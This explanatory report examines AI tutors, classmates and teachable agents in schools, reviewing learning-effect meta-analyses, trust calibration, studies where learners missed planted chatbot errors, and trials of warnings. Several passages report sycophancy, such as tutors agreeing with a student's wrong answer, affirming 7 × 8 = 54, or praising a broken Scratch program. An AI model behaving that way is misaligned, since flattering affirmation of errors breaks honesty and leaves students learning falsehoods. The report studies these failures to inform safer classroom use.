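# AI tutors and AI classmates in schools: risks and safeguards

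## Tutor, classmate and pupil: the three roles an AI can play

A pedagogical agent is a computer character or chatbot that helps someone learn. Researchers have designed such agents for about forty years. Many recent ones run on large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that generate their replies instead of choosing them from a script. Schools and universities use agents as tutors that explain lessons, classmates that join group discussions and pupils that students teach. In each role, someone has to decide how far students should trust the agent's replies and who checks them.

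Researchers define "pedagogical agent" differently. *Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education* (Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues, 2024), a review of studies with school-age learners, counts only visible characters on a screen. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) also includes programs that are only a chat window. The broader definition fits today's products better.

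Agents commonly take one of three roles, which *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?* (2021) lists as tutor, co-learner and novice. Designers present an AI tutor as knowing more than the student, and an AI classmate as roughly the student's equal. An AI pupil knows less than the student, or seems to, and the student teaches it. Researchers call an AI pupil a teachable agent, and the best-known example is Betty's Brain, which students teach by drawing a diagram of causes and effects.

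### One algebra mistake, handled three ways

Suppose a thirteen-year-old is solving 2(x + 3) = 10 and writes 2x + 3 = 10, which leads to x = 3.5. The student should also have multiplied the 3 by 2, which gives x = 2.

Suppose a student expands 2(x + 3) = 10 as 2x + 3 = 10. An AI tutor gives a hint, "Look at the bracket again. What does the 2 multiply?" If the hint fails, it shows the line 2x + 6 = 10 and leaves the rest to the student. An AI classmate, which appears to be doing the same exercise, offers a different answer, "I got 2. I multiplied the 3 too. Did you?" Because the classmate doesn't have a teacher's authority, the student has to work out whose answer is right, perhaps by putting both numbers back into the equation. An AI pupil follows the student's own explanation, writes 2x + 3 = 10 and asks, "I multiplied the x by 2 like you showed me. Do I leave the 3 alone?" The student then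 has to find the error in what looks like somebody else's work.

The risk that students will accept an AI's mistake depends on the role it plays. They have reason to look for errors when the AI is a pupil, and they can allow that an AI classmate might be wrong, but they have little reason to doubt what an AI tutor tells them.

One language model can play all three roles. The designer writes instructions, called a prompt, that tell it to teach the student, work alongside them or be taught by them. The model's knowledge stays the same, so an AI classmate can usually solve the equation and hesitates or slips because its prompt tells it to. Some systems also mix the roles. PeerGPT, an agent for children's group work, both moderates the discussion and takes part in it. MAIC, an online course system, gives the student an AI teacher, AI teaching assistants and AI classmates. Li and Zheng caution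 that such designs may conflate different forms of educational authority. A child who has learned to trust the AI teacher may trust the AI classmate just as much.

### From scripted lessons to language models

Computer tutors first appeared in school classrooms in the late 1960s. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) describes how these tutors presented a lesson in short blocks called frames, asked frequent questions and gave immediate feedback on the answers. An author had written every frame in advance.

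Intelligent tutoring systems followed in the 1970s and 1980s. They drew on a database of expert knowledge to give hints and feedback at each step of a problem. The classic design has a model of the subject, a running estimate of what the student knows, a module that picks the next teaching move, and an interface that lets the student work flexibly. Such a system can help a student who is partway through solving 2x + 3 = 10, whereas a frame-based program marks the finished answer.

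In all these systems, the computer is the teacher. *Studying with the Prince* (Chan and Baskin, 1988) proposed adding a computer companion that would learn alongside the student. The companion worked through the same material at about the student's level and could make mistakes, as a human classmate does. The title alludes to a Chinese proverb, which was linked to the idea only afterwards. In *Learning companion systems, social learning systems, and the global social learning club* (1996), Chan recalls that the idea came about by accident, during an attempt to find a use for machine learning in tutoring systems. It challenged the assumption that a computer in education must be a tutor, and today's AI classmates derive from it.

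In the 1990s, researchers began giving agents animated bodies. Herman the Bug, a cartoon insect from James Lester's group at North Carolina State University, flew about the screen and gave advice while middle-school students designed plants to survive in different environments. Much of the research that followed was about whether a character should look human, gesture or speak aloud. Conversation stayed limited because rules and simple dialogue models still determined what the character could say.

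Language models removed that limit. Li and Zheng searched five databases for work published between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and January 2025, and kept 52 studies from 1,254 records. The agents in these studies teach astronomy to primary-school children, help university students with programming, practise conversation with learners of English and write multiple-choice questions for teachers. Some agents respond only when asked, while others monitor the student's progress and intervene unprompted. Several projects have moved from a single agent to a simulated classroom. ClassMeta, for instance, adds AI classmates to a virtual-reality lesson, where they take notes, ask questions and join the discussion to encourage the human students to participate.

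A scoping review maps a field but does not measure how well anything works. Li and Zheng found few studies in ordinary classrooms and little research on how a student's prior knowledge or background changes the interaction. The models are also several generations old. One of the agents, Kids Ask, ran on GPT-3.

### What changes when nobody has written the reply

The important change for safety is in who has seen a sentence before the student does. A teacher or publisher could read the whole script of a frame-based program. Intelligent tutoring systems assembled some of their feedback on the spot, but from rules and knowledge that experts had entered for a limited subject. These systems contained errors, but a faulty rule misled every student in the same way, so somebody was likely to notice, and one repair fixed it for everyone.

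A generative agent has no script to proofread. It can answer questions its designers never thought of, which is most of its appeal, but it can also give wrong answers, and a mistake may appear in one student's conversation and never recur. Li and Zheng observe that the behaviour of these systems "cannot be fully predicted or controlled in advance", and that this complicates how schools usually approve teaching materials. A committee can approve the full text of a textbook, but for a generative agent it can approve only a model, a prompt and a sample of conversations.

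When a teacher tries out an AI agent before a lesson, the replies may not be much like those students later get. *LLM Agents for Education* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technology, lists memory among the main abilities of these agents. They keep a record of the student and adapt their replies to it, so two students who ask the same question can get different explanations, and the teacher may get yet another. TeachTune, a tool in Li and Zheng's review, generates simulated students with varied knowledge and traits so that a teacher can watch the agent respond to each of them. This shows the teacher a wider range of the agent's replies, but not all the replies students might get.

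Chu and colleagues name hallucination, meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact, and overreliance as central difficulties for agents in education. Designers can reduce hallucination by narrowing the material an agent draws on. AnatomyGPT, for medical students, does this through retrieval, which finds relevant passages in open textbooks and gives them to the model before it answers. Li and Zheng add that this approach requires subject experts and money.

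### How much students learn

Researchers have tested for decades whether agents help students, and several meta-analyses pool the results of many of these experiments. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the spread of scores. The effect is the average test score of students who used the agent minus the average of those who did not, divided by the SD. An effect of 0.20 SD would move a student from the middle of the class, the 50th percentile, to about the 58th.

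Studies of on-screen characters usually compare learning with one to learning without one. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (Schroeder, Adesope and Gilbert, 2013) found a small but significant benefit, larger for school students than for older ones. *Effectiveness of Multimedia Pedagogical Agents Predicted by Diverse Theories* (Castro-Alonso, Wong and colleagues, 2021) put the benefit at 0.20 standard deviations (SD), based on 32 comparisons with 2,104 learners. *Multimedia Learning with Animated Pedagogical Agents* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2021) reported a larger benefit for using the material on new problems, known as transfer (0.45 SD), than for remembering it (0.23 SD).

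The most recent pooled figure for school-age learners is higher. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis, then under review, that found gains of 0.42 SD in learning (70 effects) and 0.48 SD in motivation (47 effects). *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025) appears to be the published version. It is still unclear whether children gain more than adults, since Castro-Alonso and colleagues found no significant difference by age.

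Intelligent tutoring systems have produced larger effects, though estimates of their size differ considerably. Kulik and Fletcher pooled 50 evaluations that compared these systems with conventional teaching. The median gain was 0.66 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. But the gain depended heavily on the type of test, averaging 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used locally written tests and 0.13 SD in the nine that used standardized ones. Local tests tend to match what the software teaches, and Kulik and Fletcher attribute the gap to standardized tests often leaving out the problem-solving skills that the tutors taught. The smaller figure is more relevant to schools that are judged on standardized tests.

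Results for mathematics in schools look weaker still. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013) covered 26 reports on learners from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. Most of the reports compared the software with regular lessons. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper concluded that the software did no harm and may have helped a little. Kulik and Fletcher put the overall difference at about 0.05 standard deviations.

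A tutoring system can show a large gain or a loss, depending on the control group. In a separate review of college studies, which Kulik and Fletcher summarise, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found that students with a tutoring system scored 0.86 SD above students who received no instruction, 0.37 SD above those in conventional classes and 0.25 SD below those with a human tutor. In Kulik and Fletcher's own set of six reports where the control group read text taken from the software or watched recordings of other students' sessions, the median advantage was 0.24 SD. Some of the benefit evidently comes from well-prepared material and not from the interaction.

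Human tutoring is a lower benchmark than its reputation suggests. The often-repeated claim that it raises scores by 2 standard deviations (SD) comes from a 1984 article by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, which relied on two student theses. The tutored groups in those experiments also used a special programme of mastery learning, which accounted for 1.2 of the 2 SD. Kulik and Fletcher also summarise a later review of ten studies of human tutoring, which found a median gain of 0.79 SD.

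Evidence on generative agents is newer. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generative AI-Powered Pedagogical Agents Improve Learners' Academic Performance Effectively?*, pooled 27 studies and found a gain of 0.401 SD. The gain was significantly larger when teachers directed the learning than when students did. The agent's instructional role made no detectable difference, but there were few studies of each role, so the analysis could easily have missed a real one. The studies date from 2015 onwards, so the earliest predate ChatGPT by years and tested a different technology from the one now in schools.

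All these analyses measure achievement, usually with a test at the end. A class average can rise while some students learn something false from the agent, and a pooled effect size would not reveal this.

### Computers as social actors

A cartoon insect might help people learn botany because computers are social actors, according to an influential hypothesis that Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed in the 1990s. It holds that people apply social habits to machines without thinking about it and without believing that the machine is a person. In one of their experiments, a computer taught people a set of facts, and the people then rated its teaching. They gave higher ratings when the same computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did, much as they might have been polite when giving a teacher feedback in person.

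The hypothesis predicts that an agent's looks matter little, because even slight social cues trigger the response. When Castro-Alonso and colleagues tested this, gestures, motion and voice made no clear difference to how much students learned, although two-dimensional characters tended to do better (0.38 SD) than three-dimensional ones (0.11 SD). This supports the hypothesis only modestly, because 32 comparisons may be too few to reveal differences, and students who ignored the character would produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues work from a rival theory, in which each additional social cue strengthens the response.

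The two accounts differ less for AI tutors than they seem to. A language model that converses fluently, remembers a student's name and praises an effort provides plenty of cues under either account. Li and Zheng cite the PeerGPT study as an early sign of the consequences. Children in that study readily treated the agents as human and sometimes trusted what they said too much.

### Trust, reliance and the learner's position

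Trust here means a student's belief that what the AI says is right and meant to help. Reliance means asking the AI and acting on its answer. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance from the record of what students did, because a student can have one without much of the other. A student with ten minutes left before a deadline may copy an answer they half suspect is wrong, while another may think highly of the tutor but never use it.

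The right goal is calibrated trust, which is high where the AI is reliable and low where it is not. Suppose a tutor is right 98 times in 100 on linear equations and 70 times in 100 on geometry problems with diagrams. A student who trusts it equally on both is badly calibrated, even if their overall trust matches the tutor's average accuracy.

Spotting a mistake is hard for a student who is still learning the subject. A mathematics teacher who sees 2(x + 3) = 10 expanded to 2x + 3 = 10 knows at once that it is wrong. A student who makes this error lacks the knowledge needed to notice it, and would also miss it if the tutor made it. In algebra, the student can at least put the answer, 3.5, back into the original equation, get 13 instead of 10, and know that the answer is wrong without knowing why. A student cannot check an explanation of why a war broke out, or of what a poem means, in this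 way.

Students have always had to take their teachers' word, but other people provide checks on teachers. A school checks a teacher's qualifications, colleagues see the exam results, and thirty students hear the same lesson, so there is a fair chance that one of them will spot a mistake. Usually only one student hears what an AI tutor says. People also judge a speaker's competence by signs such as fluency, confidence and a ready answer, which are poor guides here because a language model can produce them whether or not the content is right.

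The student also cannot count on settling the matter by arguing back. Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. If the student insists on 3.5 and the tutor agrees, the student's attempt to check the answer ends up confirming the mistake.

The students with the most to gain from an agent may also be the most exposed to its errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents helped most when learners knew little about the subject beforehand. In two studies they review, an animated character that directed attention to the relevant part of the lesson improved learning for students with low prior knowledge but not for those who knew more.

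## Whether students notice when an AI tutor is wrong

To measure how well students notice an AI tutor's errors, researchers need to know both the share of its wrong answers and the share of its right answers that a student rejects. A student with calibrated trust rejects most of the wrong answers and few of the right ones. Rejecting here means anything that keeps the student from acting on an answer, such as reporting it, ignoring it or looking the point up in a textbook.

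Take a tutor that gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a student who rejects 15% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

| | Student accepts | Student rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right answers | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 wrong answers | 8.5 | 1.5 |

On average, such a student accepts 8.5 wrong answers and rejects 4.5 right ones, which make up most of the rejections. The effort achieves very little, because about 9% of the 94 accepted answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the original answers.

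More generally, let *e* be the share of the tutor's answers that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong answers the student rejects and *r* the share of right answers the student rejects. The share of errors among the answers the student accepts is then

*e*(1 − *w*) / [*e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

When *w* equals *r*, this reduces to *e*, so rejecting answers has not lowered the share of errors among those the student accepts. If a tutor gives 100 answers and ten are wrong, a student who rejects half of the wrong answers and half of the correct ones accepts five errors instead of ten. But the student also loses 45 correct answers, and one in ten of the accepted answers is still wrong. Students benefit from doubting the tutor only if they are more likely to reject wrong answers than correct ones.

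A questionnaire can miss this failure completely. The student in the table rejected six of 100 answers, and so might tell a researcher that the tutor is right about 94% of the time. That is close to the true figure of 90%, even though most of the student's rejections were mistakes.

### Errors planted in a statistics chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how many errors learners catch when they have every opportunity to check in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, put it in an online learning environment similar to Coursera's, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics the learners were studying. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article in Stevens News, which Tiffany Li's university publishes, describes the set-up and the main figures.

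The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems, consulting the chatbot when they wanted, and could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage them to use it.

On average, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed self-efficacy, people's belief in their ability to succeed. This may be because learners who apply a false rule and get the problem wrong blame themselves rather than the rule.

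The 15% could understate how many errors people noticed, since some may have spotted an error without pressing the button. But if many had silently noticed and worked around the errors, their accuracy would not have fallen by half. The researchers aimed each error at the topic being practised, so the accuracy gap shows the harm done when a chatbot is wrong about exactly what the learner needs. A chatbot that occasionally errs on side issues would do less harm. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning that people were not assigned to groups purely by chance, and its estimates depend on a statistical model to adjust for that.

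Learners missed the errors for several reasons. Some checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already believed, which does not help a beginner who has no view or the wrong one. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially on topics new to them, and Li attributes this partly to how eloquent and confident chatbots sound. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, add two reasons from earlier research. Learners are often overloaded because they are trying to learn the material and check the chatbot at the same time, and they put short-term gains, such as finishing a problem, ahead of understanding it.

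People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell most among women and among people who knew less about statistics beforehand. It is unclear why accuracy fell more among women.

Li suggests waiting to introduce such chatbots until students know the basics of a concept and are revising for a test. In Zhang and colleagues' review, agents helped beginners most, but some of those agents pointed students to the relevant part of a lesson, which leaves much less room for factual error than a chatbot explaining a new concept in its own words.

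### Learning from wrong feedback

At the same conference in July 2025, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues presented *When LLMs Hallucinate*, whose result seems to contradict this one. They gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems on an online learning platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, one received feedback with errors in half of the messages, one received feedback with errors in every message, and a control group received no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers measured the learning gain as the difference in scores.

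The learners whose feedback was always wrong gained significantly more than those who had no feedback. So did those whose feedback was always right. Learners with constant errors also spent more time on the task than the control group and felt more confused. The more errors a group received, the less accurate its members judged the feedback to be, and learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising bad feedback. Steinbach and colleagues think that learners noticed something was off, spent longer working it out, and learned from the effort. (They are inconsistent on whether learners found the faulty feedback useful, so that part of the result is best left aside.)

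*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites older support for this idea from research on erroneous worked examples. Students who study and correct a faulty solution can gain a deeper understanding than those who study only correct solutions. But students doing these exercises know there is an error to correct, which most participants in Li and colleagues' experiment did not.

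Both 2025 results can be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Steinbach and colleagues compared wrong feedback with no feedback, while Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that did not. Wrong feedback could easily be better than no feedback but worse than correct feedback. Learners in the mathematics trial also got feedback on problems they could work through themselves, whereas the statistics learners often depended on the chatbot to learn the concept itself. The studies also measured outcomes at different times, with Li and colleagues counting correct answers on practice problems while the false information was still fresh, and Steinbach and colleagues comparing scores before and after a lesson.

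The group with errors in half of its feedback may be the most informative, since real tutors are neither always right nor always wrong. Steinbach and colleagues list significant gains for the groups with no errors and with constant errors, but not for this group. One possible explanation is that learners can simply stop believing feedback that is always wrong, whereas feedback that is wrong half the time makes them sort the good messages from the bad, which is much harder. This is a guess, because with around 60 learners in each group, chance could also have produced the difference.

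Schools still have reason to worry about errors, because the benefit in the trial seems to have depended on learners noticing them. A tutor that is wrong once in ten or once in a hundred answers gives students far fewer reasons to suspect it than one that is wrong every time.

### Children and a tutor with a friendly voice

Adults with a textbook and a search engine caught few errors, and younger learners have fewer ways to check an answer. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, observed 23 children aged 9 to 13 at a German lower secondary school in December 2025. The children spent about 45 minutes learning Scratch, a programming language in which users snap coloured blocks together to animate characters. They worked with a voice tutor that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and could hear them and see their screens. They first watched a video explaining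 that the tutor's answers could be wrong.

The researchers examined 1,170 of the tutor's replies about the tasks and found a central factual error in 17% of them. Another 19% were imprecise or misleading. For example, the tutor told one child to look for the "repeat" block among the blue blocks, but it is orange. Even in the most accurate session, two of the 31 replies were not fully correct, so every child heard at least one imperfect answer.

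Afterwards, nine of the 23 children agreed that they trusted the tutor's answers to always be correct. Seven said they had noticed it talking nonsense or making mistakes, and nine said they had not. More than half disagreed that the tutor had helped them understand their own error, so the children could tell that they were not getting much help without being able to tell that the tutor was wrong.

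The recordings suggest the same thing. Of 1,216 things the children said to the tutor about their work, 54 were corrections, and some of those concerned its tone or pace rather than its facts. Even if each correction had addressed a different factual error, the children would have corrected only about a quarter of the 199 replies with a central error. They may have noticed other errors without mentioning them. But about nine in ten of their remarks were responses to something the tutor had asked or said, and the most common was "yes". Jacobs and colleagues note that young children often say they have understood when they have not. In one exchange, the tutor asked about the arrangement of some blocks, the child said yes, and the tutor confirmed an arrangement that was not on the screen.

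Meanwhile, the researchers judged 98% of the tutor's replies to be natural and fluent, and 17 of the 23 children found its voice friendly and patient. Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier study in which older students, aged 14 and 15, rated a voice tutor relatively high on competence although 28.6% of its feedback was incorrect.

A study of 23 children at one school cannot establish how often children in general miss errors. The researcher who classified most of the replies had also taught the classes and run the sessions, and there is no measure of how well two independent coders would have agreed. The children were also beginners, with only six programming lessons before they used the tutor.

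### What raises and lowers trust

People trust an agent less when its performance gets bad enough. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (2024), 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, heard an agent's recommendation, judged how far they trusted it, and then gave a final answer. The four agents varied in how human they seemed: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' recommendations got steadily worse, from 100% correct to 67.5%, then 50% and finally 0%.

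Trust fell as the recommendations got worse. The researchers had expected more human-like agents to lose less trust. Trust fell differently from one agent to another, but there was little evidence that human-likeness protected trust in any of them.

This result is more encouraging about calibration than the chatbot experiments, but the conditions were favourable. Participants had committed to a guess before hearing the agent, so they could always compare its recommendation with their own. The agent's accuracy also fell drastically, whereas a school tutor's is more likely to stay at 90% or 99% and to be worse on some topics than on others. If a tutor is right nine times in ten and a student catches 15% of its errors, the student will notice one or two errors in every hundred answers, which gives them little reason to lower their trust.

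An AI agent's appearance can raise trust before the agent has given any answers. According to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*, Fu-Chia Yang, Siqi Guo and Christos Mousas had people meet two AI agents in virtual reality. One looked and sounded like a game development professor the participants knew, and the other had a generic appearance. Both had the same knowledge of game development, but participants rated the familiar agent as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable.

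Guo sees this as useful for teaching, because familiarity may put students at ease and help them take the content seriously. But it also risks making students trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, since the professor's reputation isn't evidence that the software is right. If the higher ratings carry over into behaviour, students will reject fewer of the agent's answers, whether right or wrong. However, the experiment measured opinions of the agents, so it doesn't show that anyone would accept more errors. Its results are also compatible with the vocabulary study, because a familiar face may raise initial trust in an agent while the agent's answers may still determine how long that trust lasts.

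### Using an AI without believing it

Lowering students' trust in AI may do less than expected, because students sometimes consult an AI even when they don't believe it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for over an hour each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering concepts, one written by a person and one by an AI. Some explanations were wrong, and the researchers at times hid, revealed or swapped the labels showing which was which. The students also discussed their choices and their study habits.

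The students trusted human experts such as teaching assistants, who they said knew the subject and where students struggled. But they avoided asking them for help because it meant bothering someone and risking embarrassment. They used AI heavily even though they distrusted it, citing its hallucinations and weak mathematics. One student called AI "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another valued being able to check things privately, without being judged, and admitted to using AI "way more than I probably should".

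Pal and colleagues conclude that trust in a source depends on whether it seems competent and reliable, while reliance on it depends more on whether it is available, whether it is anonymous and how socially uncomfortable it is to ask. If so, making an AI more accurate or better at explaining itself may change what students think of it without changing how often they use it. A school that wants students to take their doubts to a teacher would also have to make the teacher easier to approach.

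A sample of eight adult computer science students who know something about how AI fails cannot show how common this pattern is, and the evidence on reliance comes from their own accounts of their habits. *Understanding human-AI trust in education* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2025), a survey of 229 undergraduates about AI chatbots, gives some support to the idea that trust and use are separate. It distinguishes human-like trust, the kind people have in a person based on ability, goodwill and integrity, from system-like trust, the kind they have in a tool that works reliably. Human-like trust better predicted students' willingness to depend on a chatbot, while system-like trust better predicted whether they intended to use it and found it useful. Students can thus regard a chatbot as a handy tool without seeing it as an honest adviser. The survey recorded intentions at one point in time, so it cannot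 establish that either kind of trust causes use.

Doubt is still somewhat useful to a student who keeps using the AI. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more of its errors, even though everyone used the same chatbot. But doubt only helps if the student then checks the explanation, and a student working alone late at night may have neither the energy nor the means to do that.

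### How often current models are wrong

Whether students notice errors matters more when AI tutors make more of them. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks language models difficult factual questions and records whether each model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result, answering 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined, or only partly answered, the remaining 9%.

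The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%. The lowest rate was 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4, and the next lowest was 8%, for a small model called LFM3-1.7B. A small model can do well on this measure because declining to answer lowers the rate, however few questions the model can answer correctly. Students are better off when a model declines, because a wrong guess looks just like a right answer, while "I don't know" prompts them to try another source.

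Models have improved quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when Artificial Analysis launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the newer scores come from a harder test. Neither version resembles homework. The 6,000 questions in an earlier version came from academic and industry sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model that gets 12% of such questions wrong will probably make far fewer errors when explaining the causes of a famous war or expanding a bracket.

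Error rates in actual tutoring can be very low. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial in which human tutors reviewed messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for education. They flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. One of the five misstated a number the student had given, and another had Chinese characters in the middle of an English sentence. With a tutor this accurate, a student who rejected just 5% of the correct messages would discard about 180 of them while trying to avoid five with errors.

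But a tutor can fail a student without stating anything false. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers configured themselves, distinguishes two such failures. In a missed error, the chatbot overlooks a student's mistake or affirms it, for example by congratulating a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54. In a false error, it marks a correct answer as wrong, perhaps because a valid proof differs from the answer key. Students find missed errors particularly hard to notice because the tutor is confirming what they already think. Some missed errors come from sycophancy and others from the tutor misreading the work.

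*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for both failures, which questions with a single factual answer do not do. It asked seven language models to judge single steps in logic proofs from a university course, then compared their verdicts with a map of every valid step. Some steps were the best available, some were valid but roundabout, and some were wrong. Across 10,836 judgments, the models recognised the best steps almost perfectly, but too often rejected roundabout steps and approved wrong ones. Giving them the expert solution did not fix this. All seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and language models playing students wrote the steps, so the results provide little evidence of how often today's best models fail. They do show that a model that does well when students are right can still do badly when students most need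 correcting.

The Scratch tutor had the same weakness with real children. Before the classroom sessions, one of the researchers tested it in a quiet room with a studio microphone, on 24 projects that each had one planted error. In this pilot, the tutor missed the error in 8 of the 51 replies where there was one to find, or 16%. With the children, it missed the error in 371 of 603, or 62%, though several of those replies could concern the same unresolved mistake. One child complained to someone else in the room that they had told the tutor the program didn't run properly and it said that was great. The children spoke briefly and interrupted the tutor, and the microphone picked up remarks not meant for the tutor, but Jacobs and colleagues could not determine which of these, if any, caused the tutor's mistakes. Counting only replies with a central factual error would not have shown how much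 worse the tutor did with children, because their share hardly changed, from 15% in the pilot to 17% in the classroom, while the share that were imprecise or misleading rose from 5% to 19%.

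## Warnings, expressed doubt and shorter answers

Many chatbots always display a notice that they can make mistakes. Such a warning can make students more suspicious, so that they reject more of the AI's answers whether right or wrong, or more discerning, so that they reject more of the wrong answers and keep the right ones. Suspicion is much easier to produce than discernment but does far less good.

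In the earlier example, the tutor gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a student who sees no warning rejects 15% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. If a blanket warning doubled the rejection of wrong answers to 30% and tripled the rejection of right answers to 15%, the student would catch 1.5 more errors but reject nine more right answers. These effects are illustrative, not measurements of a real warning.

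| Student | Errors caught, of 10 | Good answers lost, of 90 | Errors among accepted answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.0% | 0.61 |
| More suspicious | 3 | 13.5 | 8.4% | 0.51 |
| More discerning | 3 | 4.5 | 7.6% | 1.12 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), is a measure that psychologists use for how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart. With *w* as the share of wrong answers the student rejects and *r* as the share of right ones,

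d′ = *z*(*w*) − *z*(*r*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A student who rejects both kinds equally often scores 0, and one who rejects more right answers than wrong ones scores below 0. The suspicious student catches twice as many errors as the unwarned one and is still slightly worse at telling right from wrong.

Several of the best-known trials of warnings cannot show this difference, because their students did not get a balanced mix of right and wrong answers.

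### Telling students that the tutor can be wrong

In autumn 2025, Nagashima and colleagues tested a warning on 252 seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a secondary school in Tokyo. The students spent about half an hour, over two lessons, solving systems of linear equations with a tutor that appeared as a cartoon fox called Maddox. They all saw a pop-up message three times, once for each new solution method. The researchers randomly split each class into two groups. In the pop-ups, they only asked one group to read Maddox's messages carefully. They told the other group that Maddox could make mistakes and that students should think critically about its guidance. Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had written all the hints and feedback in advance.

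The warned students asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate (0.49 compared with 0.46) or in time spent on each step.

Maddox's hints were always correct, so a well-calibrated student would have believed them all, and the experiment could not show whether the warning helped anyone tell good hints from bad. The warned students' requests for extra hints may not have been a sign of healthy caution. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that these students may have doubted a hint and asked for another to clarify it, or may have become less sure of themselves and wanted more support. In the second case, the warning would have increased their reliance on the tutor. Some may also have clicked through the hints to get to the answer, a habit researchers call help abuse. Whether the warned students learned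 more is unknown, because cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test and the researchers did not report the scores.

By contrast, the tutor in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gave mostly poor advice. The study offered a GPT-4 tutor to 199 undergraduates on a database course in Canada, and for some of them every reply ended with a disclaimer. The students answered a hard question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. Scores, marked out of 1, fell by 0.05 with the disclaimer and by 0.14 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Because following the tutor tended to lower scores, a student who ignored it altogether would have done as well as one who spotted its mistakes. Across the class, students became more confident in their answers even though their scores fell.

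In Estonia, Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 students in their last year of school eight mathematics puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Unlike in the previous two experiments, the recommendations were balanced, with four right and four wrong. Before starting, a randomly chosen group spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only a general introduction.

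Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected significantly more of the right ones, 36.8% compared with 19.1%. Based on the group averages, d′ fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The share of accepted recommendations that were wrong rose slightly, from 41% to 44%. This is the closest real case to the suspicious student in the table, but with a sample of 36, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

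Thinking for longer did not obviously help either. Students who took more time to decide accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. They may have spent longer on the puzzles where they distrusted ChatGPT. The evidence on short texts is mixed. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. However, its participants were university students, and Puppart and Aru suspect that people may trust the simulated AI systems of earlier experiments differently from a language model.

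### Doubt in every answer, or only in the doubtful ones

A designer can have the chatbot express doubt in its replies instead of warning learners beforehand. In a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, a chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply it gave on a science and technology subject. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect responses, but the effects on learning were mixed.

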